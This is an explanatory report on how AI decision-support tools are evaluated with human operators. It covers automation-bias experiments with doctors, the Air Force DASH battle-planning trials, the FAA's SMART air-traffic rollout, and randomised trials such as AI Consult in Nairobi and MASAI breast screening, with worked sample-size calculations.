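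In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial with AI-trained doctors. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for those given unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

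That average covers all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the drop in them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70 per cent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been even larger. But every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

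Wrong advice had a smaller effect in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to agree with the AI about whether the figure was above 25 per cent. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a correct judgement 38 times. The researchers put automation bias at 7 per cent (38 of 560), but the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert had already made a mistake. The rate was higher among assessments in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

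### Which changes helped

Doctors in the Pakistani trial were still susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it could not measure whether the training made them less susceptible.

An interface change looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which again contained planted errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

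The cues may work less well outside the experiment, because a second model can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted into sound advice more easily than one that language models tend to make themselves. If all the models make the same error, the light will be green and the doctor will get no warning. Repeating the trial with ChatGPT's natural errors would show how much this matters.

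Another approach is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The written cases were of patients with severe breathing problems, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, a combination of these or none of them. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician replaced the wrong predictions. It also replaced a few correct ones, to imitate an imperfect filter. The table covers only the conditions for which the filter would hide the prediction.

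| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions stopped the rise in unnecessary treatment but not the rise in missed treatment. Some clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had all confirmed that they understood the message. Suppressing uncertain sepsis alerts to spare the nurses could likewise reassure them about patients who are ill.

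Even this partial success depended on a filter that no hospital has, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real filter would have to estimate which predictions were wrong. Clinicians who had used such tools before recovered all the accuracy they had lost, while clinicians new to them recovered only a quarter of it. This might be a reason to have clinicians practice with the tool before live use. However, the experienced group also contained more physicians and more older people, and Jabbour and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

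### Battle plans in Las Vegas

In 2025, the US Air Force held three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force public affairs article, describes the first experiment. Battle managers worked through a simulated combat scenario without the tools, then similar ones with them. With the tools, they took a seventh as long to make decisions on average, and the software made errors at about the same rate as people. Since the unaided scenario always came first, practice may explain part of the speedup.

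The second experiment raised the doubts about whether the plans were usable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, making the tools about 400 times as fast per plan. But Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, said that not all the plans were viable. He told The War Zone that a tool might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies.

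Errors like this are dangerous because the rest of the plan looks sensible, so someone has to check the plan carefully. At two minutes per plan, an officer would take 20 minutes to check ten plans, longer than the staff needed to write three. Two of the software teams each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Checking 6,000 at one minute each would take 100 hours. The speed is useful only if the tools can also narrow the list to a few plans worth checking.

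Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. As with the revised Hawk agent, only testing on new problems would show whether the gain carries over.

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans in the third experiment were viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. It does not show how well people planned with the tools' help, which a commander would need to know.

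Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified substitutes for what planners normally use. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing for its software, and the quoted speeds probably exclude the time this took. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

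The simulator was limited, so the organisers also introduced weather by hand, as events such as airfield closures and delays. The third experiment may therefore have been a poor test of whether the tools had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days. The series has continued in 2026. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, says that researchers collected workload data in the latest round but gives no accuracy figures.

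### Forecasters and experimental guidance

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) tests new forecasting tools alongside the live service. During the storm season, forecasters and researchers meet at its Hazardous Weather Testbed in Oklahoma and write experimental forecasts and warnings for the day's real weather (NOAA, *The Spring Experiment*). The 2025 forecasting experiment ran from 28 April to 30 May, according to its plan (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2025, *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2025*). Participants judged the skill and usefulness of five AI weather models that forecast severe weather seven days ahead. NOAA ran the test because such models had outperformed traditional ones in other evaluations but had undergone little testing in operational conditions (NOAA, 2025).

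Testbeds have an advantage over hospital experiments because researchers can see which forecast was right within a week. But a five-week testbed has only about 25 working days, and one storm system can dominate several of them, so a model that handles one stormy week well can look better than it is.

Participants' ratings are also easy to overinterpret. OpenSnow's *StormNet ranks first outperforming Google and other models* reports that the company's own model came first in the 2026 experiment, based on ratings by hundreds of forecasters. The ratings show that forecasters liked the guidance, which matters because they might ignore guidance they dislike, but not that anyone made better forecasts with it. NOAA could test that by giving the guidance to a random half of the participants and comparing both groups' experimental forecasts with the storms that followed.

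### Volunteers and tired operators

The training-room experiment will probably overstate how many errors a nurse would catch on the ward. She knows that researchers are watching her and has probably guessed that some of the alerts are wrong. People also look less carefully for errors they rarely see. In both ChatGPT trials with planted errors, half the cases contained one, while wrong-patient messages might turn up once a year on the ward.

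Other differences can make experiments overstate automation bias. On the ward, a clinician can look at the patient, ask a colleague and take the pulse again. She also cares more about the result than a volunteer who gets a gift card for a 20-minute survey. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had recruited online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. Where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent.

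There is less evidence on tiredness. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change the rate of automation bias, which stayed at about 7 per cent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. Cusacovich and colleagues tested whether the assistant helped less after several consultations in a short time, but the result was inconclusive. Their doctors worked from home with a headset in a quiet room. An experiment of an hour or two also cannot reproduce months of false alarms or show whether staff will stop using the tool during real shifts.

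These experiments are therefore better for choosing between two versions of a screen than for predicting an error rate on the ward. The hospital could make the prediction more realistic by testing some nurses at the end of a night shift, with interruptions and only an occasional planted error. If tired nurses catch 30 per cent of wrong-patient messages instead of 60 per cent, they would miss an average of 2.3 before the first catch pauses the alert, up from 0.7. The hospital should plan its pilot around the higher average.

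## First live use by a small group of operators

In a supervised pilot, a few operators use the tool in live service for the first time. For the sepsis alert, the operators are the six nurses, and a senior doctor checks every alert. Mistakes can now affect patients, so the hospital has to decide beforehand who takes part, how they report problems and how to withdraw the alert.

### Setting up the pilot

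If six of the ward's 30 nurses are to try the alert first, a useful group would include a new nurse, one who works mostly nights, and at least one who doubts that the alert is worth having. Taking the first six volunteers would be easier but less useful. Senior and junior staff can respond differently to the same tool, as the PROLIFERATE_AI study found with RAPIDx, which helps emergency staff assess patients with possible heart problems. It would therefore be hard to tell from a pilot with only senior nurses how new ones will cope.

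Before their first shift, the nurses need to know which measurements the alert uses, when it is unreliable and how to switch it off. They can also practise on cases with planted errors, which gives the hospital a rough estimate of how often each nurse catches them. Training is not enough on its own, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial followed bad advice even after a 20-hour course.

Nurses need a phone number that reaches someone with the authority to act, even at 3 am, and a button on each alert to report alerts that look odd but not dangerous. If nobody replies to these reports, nurses will stop sending them. Some will also hesitate to criticise a project their manager supports, so they need a way to report problems to someone else.

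The hospital should log every override and have the nurse choose a reason from a short list. A high override rate can reflect good judgement rather than distrust of the tool. Suppose the nurses receive 200 alerts, call a doctor after 100 and dismiss the other 100. The senior doctor's review shows that 60 of the 200 alerts were correct, and that the nurses dismissed 94 of the 140 false ones. Their judgement was mostly good, and the hospital should concentrate on the six correct alerts they dismissed. If dismissals fell to 20 in the second month without any improvement in the alert, the nurses would probably have stopped checking.

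Rollback means returning to an earlier version, or to the way the ward worked before the tool arrived. The hospital should rehearse it on a quiet shift and time it. Staff also need a list of patients whose alerts nurses have received but not yet answered, because switching off the software does not deal with those alerts.

### What DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report

DECIDE-AI, a guideline by Vasey and colleagues for early live studies, has 17 items specific to AI and ten that apply to clinical studies generally. Many of the 17 concern the users. Researchers should explain how they recruited and trained users, how often users worked with the tool, and whether they used it as intended. They should also report how often users agreed with the tool, why users departed from its advice, and when the advice changed their minds.

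Under other items, researchers should state the tool's version, describe any change made during the study, and report whether results shifted afterwards. They should separate errors in the recommendations from faults in the supporting equipment and mistakes by users, because each needs a different fix. They should also look for learning curves, since how a nurse handles her first ten alerts may be a poor guide to how she handles the next hundred.

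The DECIDE-AI items on use prevent a common misunderstanding about how evenly operators used a tool. A report that six nurses used an alert 300 times could mean that each used it 50 times, or that one used it 250 times and the others ten times each. DECIDE-AI is a guide to writing up a study, but a hospital should read it before the pilot starts, because staff can't work out three weeks later why a nurse dismissed an alert if nobody recorded the reason.

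### Giving a tool more authority step by step

A pilot can also limit what the tool may do. The table shows four levels of authority for a version of the sepsis system that can order blood tests.

| Authority | What the system does | If the nurse does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Suggests a test | No test |
| Act after approval | Prepares the order and sends it once the nurse approves | No test |
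| Act subject to veto | Sends the order after ten minutes unless the nurse cancels it | The test goes ahead |
| Act alone | Sends the order at once | The test goes ahead |

The step from approval to veto matters most, because a test then goes ahead, rather than being held back, when a nurse is too busy to respond. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 tests, of which 50 are wrong. Nurses review 80 per cent of the proposals in time and catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones they review. Under approval, they review 40 wrong proposals and let 16 through, and the system does not order the ten they don't review. Under veto, those ten also go ahead, so the system orders 26 wrong tests. A system acting alone would order all 50.

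On a very busy night, the nurses might look at only 40 per cent of the proposals. At that rate, eight wrong orders per 1,000 proposals would go ahead under approval and 38 under veto. A veto therefore protects patients least when the ward is busiest. But approval would also delay 570 of the 950 correct tests, because the nurses would not have looked at them.

How much authority a tool gets should depend on the action as well as the tool. An unnecessary blood test does little harm, so the hospital might let the software order tests unless staff veto them, but only let it advise on antibiotics. Before increasing the tool's authority, evaluators should examine its original proposals, not just the orders that nurses approved.

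### SMART's limited launch

In 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took an air traffic planning tool from a limited launch to nationwide use in 50 days. The tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. It predicts congestion and suggests schedules and routes to avoid it. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, is building SMART under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million that also covers other traffic-flow software. According to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, Alaska Airlines and other carriers already use a similar tool from the company.

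Officials had said little in public about tests of SMART's advice. In May, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that three competing companies had built digital twins of US airspace that represented it "at about a 96% confidence level" (CAPA, *US FAA Administrator*, 2026). He did not explain what the figure measured. Even a twin that reproduces ordinary traffic well may give poor advice in a storm. In June, an FAA adviser promised a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above (CAPA, *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment*, 2026). Three months before the launch, key details of what the software would do were still undecided.

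Limited operations began on 21 September in the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes the aim as reducing delays and cancellations, rather than improving safety. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised a slow rollout and suggested that travellers might not notice a difference by Christmas. Chemello (2026), in *Feds Begin Leaving The Skies To AI In DC*, reported that full nationwide use was expected in 2028.

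SMART's main users are traffic managers, who plan the flow of aircraft through the whole airspace. FAA specialists in Washington review its output and send recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. The command centre passes the recommendations to facilities, where local managers decide whether to adopt them. SMART therefore has the lowest degree of authority in the table.

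The first permitted uses are less clear. Bedford said on launch day that the FAA was already making subtle changes to aircraft trajectories and advising the command centre about weather. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reported a plan to start by rescheduling flights cancelled by bad weather, and to coordinate schedules and trajectories later.

Several people can stop a bad recommendation, but each may assume that someone else has checked it. The FAA could test these checks by planting flawed recommendations in an exercise and counting how many each group catches. It could also publish how many of SMART's real recommendations each group rejects.

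### Planning traffic and keeping aircraft apart

Traffic managers plan hours or days ahead, using measures such as delaying departures or sending flights around a storm, so that no part of the airspace gets more aircraft than its controllers can handle. Controllers keep individual aircraft apart, often with only minutes to act. Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and control centres, and that controllers retain authority over separation (MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*).

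SMART uses predictive machine learning rather than generative AI, according to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*. It also cannot instruct a pilot to climb. This answers some of the criticism of the tool, including House Democrats' worry that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information", a fault usually associated with chatbots.

A bad plan can still make a controller's work harder. Suppose the controllers in a sector can comfortably handle 15 aircraft at once. SMART predicts that a gap between two storms will stay open, the traffic managers accept its route, and 20 aircraft are on their way when the gap closes. The controllers now have to turn or hold aircraft while the weather gets worse. They have less room for error, even though the software has not put any two aircraft too close together. The FAA should therefore count overloaded sectors and measure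 controllers' workload, as well as minutes saved.

### Objections from controllers and Congress

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had played no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation, so it could not say how the tool would affect its members (Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). The union was not hostile to the idea. In April, its president, Nick Daniels, had said that the country lacked a system to help manage its airspace "before the day even begins" (AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*).

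On launch day, Don Beyer, a Democratic representative whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend SMART. According to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, he had heard that controllers were neither consulted on the design nor trained to use the tool. He wanted their feedback and independent stress tests to establish that it was safe. His constituents were already uneasy because a collision near the airport had killed 67 people in January 2025.

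Duffy called Beyer's criticism "complete stupidity" and replied that SMART's weather predictions would help people make better decisions. That explains why the tool might be useful, but it does not answer a question about testing. According to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026), a conversation with Bedford did ease some of Beyer's worries.

Beyer nevertheless helped lead a letter on 9 October in which more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. They had heard that some frontline safety staff learned of the launch only days before it or not at all (FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). They also asked how the tool would perform in severe weather or during an outage, what standards it had to meet before further deployment, and who would be responsible if its advice contributed to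 an accident. Duffy replied that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace.

Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they questioned why the FAA had started in such congested airspace. One reason to start there is that a tool for managing congestion would get little use in quiet airspace. But mistakes would have been less serious in a quieter region while the FAA found faults in the procedures, and it could have moved to Washington afterwards.

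### Fifty days to nationwide use

After the Washington launch, the FAA extended SMART to its control centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, according to a Russian news article, *ИИ-система за $875 млн будет помогать управлять воздушным движением* (2026). On 10 November, the FAA announced an extension to all 22 centres that control traffic between airports (Broderick, *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, 2026).

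AVweb reports that, according to FAA figures published with the announcement, SMART had contributed to new routes for 180 flights since the launch, or fewer than four a day. On average, the flights took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel each, saving 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons in total.

These figures describe only rerouted flights. To judge the tool, an outsider would also need to know how many recommendations people rejected, how the FAA estimated the savings, and what happened to other traffic. If 180 flights each saved 10 minutes but 300 others each lost six minutes making room for them, there would be no overall time savings. The FAA gave the example of a cargo flight to Dallas–Fort Worth that got a shorter route, but no separate data on passenger flights.

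The criteria for expanding are even harder to find. The FAA had planned a 90-day validation period, which would have ended around 20 December. In October, lawmakers asked what standards SMART had to meet before nationwide use, but AVweb notes that the November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. Davis reports that officials did say phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion. Without the results or the thresholds, nobody outside the agency can tell whether SMART passed a required check before the FAA expanded its use.

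Twenty-four House Democrats asked on 24 November what data had justified the move. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of deployment (AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). If these allegations are true, the retaliation undermines the pilot program, because the FAA depends on its staff to report faults.

The lawmakers also mentioned a nationwide halt to departures on 13 November, three days after the expansion. It lasted nearly five hours and led to cancellations for an estimated 1.5 million passengers, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA blamed a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART as the cause. SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, and the timing alone is no reason to doubt the FAA's explanation.

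At the hearing on 1 December, Bedford said that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines. It had expanded the tool because aviation companies and other interested groups wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. When Representative Hank Johnson pressed him for benchmarks showing that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named no specific ones. He said that a safety officer was working with the team and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems. He also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's predictions could have helped planners route flights around the storm, which is a reason to test the tool but not evidence that it works.

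Bedford's explanation has some merit. Traffic managers can reject SMART's advice, which makes a fast expansion less dangerous, although it doesn't show that the advice is good. And 180 flights are too few to show how SMART performs in different regions and seasons. But if the FAA expanded SMART to collect evidence, the nationwide system is a much larger pilot and needs published criteria for continuing or stopping.

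### What operators contribute

Operators know things about their work that developers would struggle to find in the data. A nurse knows that the night laboratory releases results in batches, and an air traffic controller knows which routes become difficult when pilots ask to avoid a storm. Operators who help design the tool can point out such problems before engineers build it around a wrong assumption. During a live trial, they can explain why they ignored advice that looked sensible.

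The people involved in SMART seem to have been mainly those who stood to gain from it. Delta's chief executive said that the airline was "actively engaged in the development process" (ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*). Airlines benefit directly from shorter flights, while controllers have to cope if a plan sends too many aircraft into one sector. By excluding the controllers' union, the FAA lost an independent source of criticism and a way to hear complaints that members would not want to sign. The exclusion does not show that SMART is unsafe, or even that the FAA failed to consult individual traffic managers.

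Operators may reject a useful tool because they fear for their jobs, or praise a poor one because it saves typing. Nurses who helped design the sepsis alert may be reluctant to criticize it, so the hospital should also include nurses who had no part in the design. It should compare what all of them say with the override log and the patients' outcomes.

### Volunteers and rare harm

A pilot staffed by enthusiasts can make a tool look safer than it will be in general use. Suppose the six volunteers catch 60 per cent of wrong-patient messages because they are interested in the alert and read it carefully, while the other 24 nurses on the ward would catch only 35 per cent. Once all 30 nurses use the alert, the average catch rate would fall from 60 to 40 per cent. Choosing the six at random would reduce this bias, though nurses who dislike the alert might still refuse to take part.

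Close supervision has a similar effect. If the pilot produces 20 wrong messages, and the nurses catch 12 and the senior doctor catches six of the rest, two get through. Without the doctor's review, eight would get through, even if the nurses were just as careful. The hospital should therefore record who caught each error and withdraw the supervision gradually.

Six nurses are also too few to reveal every way of misusing the alert. If one nurse in ten misunderstands what it means when no alert appears, there is a 53 per cent chance that none of the six does. Using 20 nurses would lower that chance to 12 per cent, but having the same six use the alert for another month would not lower it.

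Small pilot tests can also miss rare harm. SMART helped to reroute 180 flights before its nationwide launch. If a tool causes serious harm once in every 1,000 uses, there is an 84 per cent chance that none occurs in 180 uses. Pilot tests are much better at finding common problems. A fault that disrupts one use in 20 has a 92 per cent chance of appearing in the first 50 uses, while the alert is still confined to one ward.

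## Randomised trials in live service

Even a pilot that exposes no serious faults doesn't show whether patients do better with the tool. Suppose the death rate among patients with sepsis falls from 15 to 12 per cent in the six months after a hospital introduces a sepsis alert. The alert may have caused the fall, but so may a new consultant, a milder winter or the extra attention that any new project brings. Hospitals also tend to buy a tool after a bad spell, and bad spells often end on their own. If the hospital compares these patients with a group treated over the same period without the alert, it can separate the alert's effect from these other causes.

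SHAKED is an assistant based on several language models at Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel. After six months of use in the emergency departments, its developers said it had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes (Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026)). *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a four-week study of two emergency units working in parallel, only one of which had the tool. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both. Consultations took about nine minutes less in the unit with SHAKED, but that difference could be due to chance. The developers measured slightly different things, possibly over a different period. But because they had no comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the hour they reported came from SHAKED.

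A parallel unit is better than no comparison, but it may have sicker patients or more experienced doctors. Random assignment leaves such differences to chance, and researchers can calculate how large they are likely to be.

### What to randomise

The hospital group in the sepsis example selects twenty of its forty wards at random. It could also have randomised patients, nurses or each ward's start date.

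| What the hospital randomises | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The software shows alerts for half the patients on each ward | The same nurse looks after both groups |
| Operators | Half the nurses see alerts | Nurses share patients and advice |
| Wards or hospitals | Twenty of forty wards get the alert | With few units, one unusual ward can distort the result |
| Date of introduction | Every ward gets the alert, in random order, four wards a month | Other changes during those months can look like an effect of the alert |

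Randomising individual patients usually requires the fewest participants, but operators can carry habits from one group to the other. After a month of alerts, a nurse may learn that confusion and a fast pulse often come before sepsis, and look for them in patients whose alerts the software hides. Suppose the alert reduces late treatment from 30 to 20 per cent, but her habit reduces it to 25 per cent among patients without alerts. The trial will then show half the true effect and need roughly four times as many patients to detect it.

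Randomising whole wards avoids most of this, provided nurses rarely move between them. Randomising the start date suits a hospital group that has already decided to install the alert everywhere but cannot train all the staff at once. The analysts then need to compare wards with and without the alert in the same month, because a simple before-and-after comparison would bring back the problem of the mild winter.

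CONSORT-AI, an extension of the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends that researchers state which version of the AI they tested, how they selected its input data and how its output contributed to decisions. It also recommends that they analyse the AI's errors. SPIRIT-AI is the equivalent guideline for trial plans.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult is one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes as well as clinicians' decisions. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, had already studied the tool in 39,849 patient visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025). That study also randomised clinicians, as *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2026) explains, and some of its researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.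 The later trial covered more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026.

Clinicians in both groups typed their notes into the same electronic record system. For one group, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o checked the notes in the background when, for example, the clinician entered a diagnosis or treatment. A green signal meant it had found no problem, yellow offered advice, and red warned of a serious concern that the clinician should review. Clinicians could reject any of the advice. An earlier version had worked only when the clinician clicked a button, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*.

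In one case, a four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, and the clinician thought he had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect (WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*). The clinician found the tool's advice useful about half the time.

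The researchers measured both the quality of care and what happened to patients. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed the notes without knowing which clinicians had used AI, and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans better in the AI group. This blinding protects against favouritism, but AI Consult also checks the notes for gaps, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes about the same care. The trial plan, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), also called for staff to contact patients on days 3 and 14 to ask whether their symptoms had improved and whether they had needed more care.

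Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent of the other patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Hospital admissions, deaths, patient satisfaction and overall antibiotic prescribing were similar in both groups, although clinicians with AI chose cheaper antibiotics.

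Public accounts of the main result conflict. WEMU, carrying a report by the US broadcaster NPR, gives a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures with AI, whereas the university's percentages imply an increase of about 10 per cent, from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. Both accounts call the difference statistically insignificant. Even if the university's two percentages were swapped, the decrease would be only 9 per cent.

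The 23 per cent may come from an analysis that adjusts for differences between the groups, but those differences would have to be large. Suppose treatment normally fails for 4 per cent of high-risk patients and 1 per cent of the rest, and AI reduces both rates by 23 per cent. High-risk patients would then have to make up about 62 per cent of the AI group and 33 per cent of the other group to produce the university's raw figures. Random assignment should usually prevent such an imbalance, though it is less reliable with few clinicians.

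Neither figure is good evidence that AI Consult changed the failure rate. If each group had about 4,800 patients, the university's percentages amount to roughly 106 failures against 96. The plausible difference then ranges from about four fewer failures per 1,000 patients to eight more, and the range is wider still because each clinician treated many patients. The trial found no evidence of harm, but it was too small to rule out modest harm.

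### How many patients a trial needs

A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the outcome rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent when the tool has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent power, which means that it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To tell a failure rate of 2.0 per cent from one of 1.8 per cent:

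n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.002² ≈ 73,000

The trial would need about 146,000 patients in total. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the AI Consult study, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000. The numbers are this large mostly because the difference to be detected is small, and halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

| Change to detect | Patients in each group |
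|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 |
| Good treatment plans rise from 60% to 65% | 1,500 |

With 4,800 patients in each group, a trial has 80 per cent power only if the tool reduces failures from 2.0 to about 1.3 per cent. Few people would expect on-screen advice to achieve a reduction that large, because many of the patients have colds that will clear up anyway.

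These numbers apply when researchers randomise patients one by one. If they randomise clinicians instead, each extra patient adds less information, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The required number of patients is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how alike their results are. With 100 patients per clinician and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial needs about twice as many patients. Recruiting more clinicians is then more useful than following each one for longer.

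### Breast screening in Sweden

A trial may only need to show that a tool saves time without making results worse. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, tested whether AI could save radiologists' time without causing them to miss more cancers. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10, and only scans that scored 10 were read by two radiologists. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

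*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 individually randomised women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18.

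The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. The top of the range is an 18 per cent increase, so AI passed narrowly. The range also includes no difference, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also calls the 12 per cent fall non-significant.

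The evidence that AI found more cancers at screening is stronger. The panel gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the gap was smaller, at 6.1 against 5.1, and not quite statistically significant (*Augmentation or erosion?*).

Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would have caused harm. With AI support, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. Some may be dangerous cancers found early, and others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have troubled the woman. Sensitivity, measured here as the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, but it can't be used to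 distinguish between these two groups. It would have risen to about 78 per cent even if interval cancers had not fallen.

The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, where overdiagnosis is a greater concern. The next screening round would be a good test, because fewer dangerous cancers should turn up then if AI finds them early.

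### Heart attacks and emergency calls

The RAPIDx trial randomly assigned 12 hospitals in South Australia to use an AI tool in their emergency departments or carry on as usual, with six in each group. The tool estimates whether a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, comes from a blocked artery or from something else, such as sepsis or kidney disease. It then recommends treatment.

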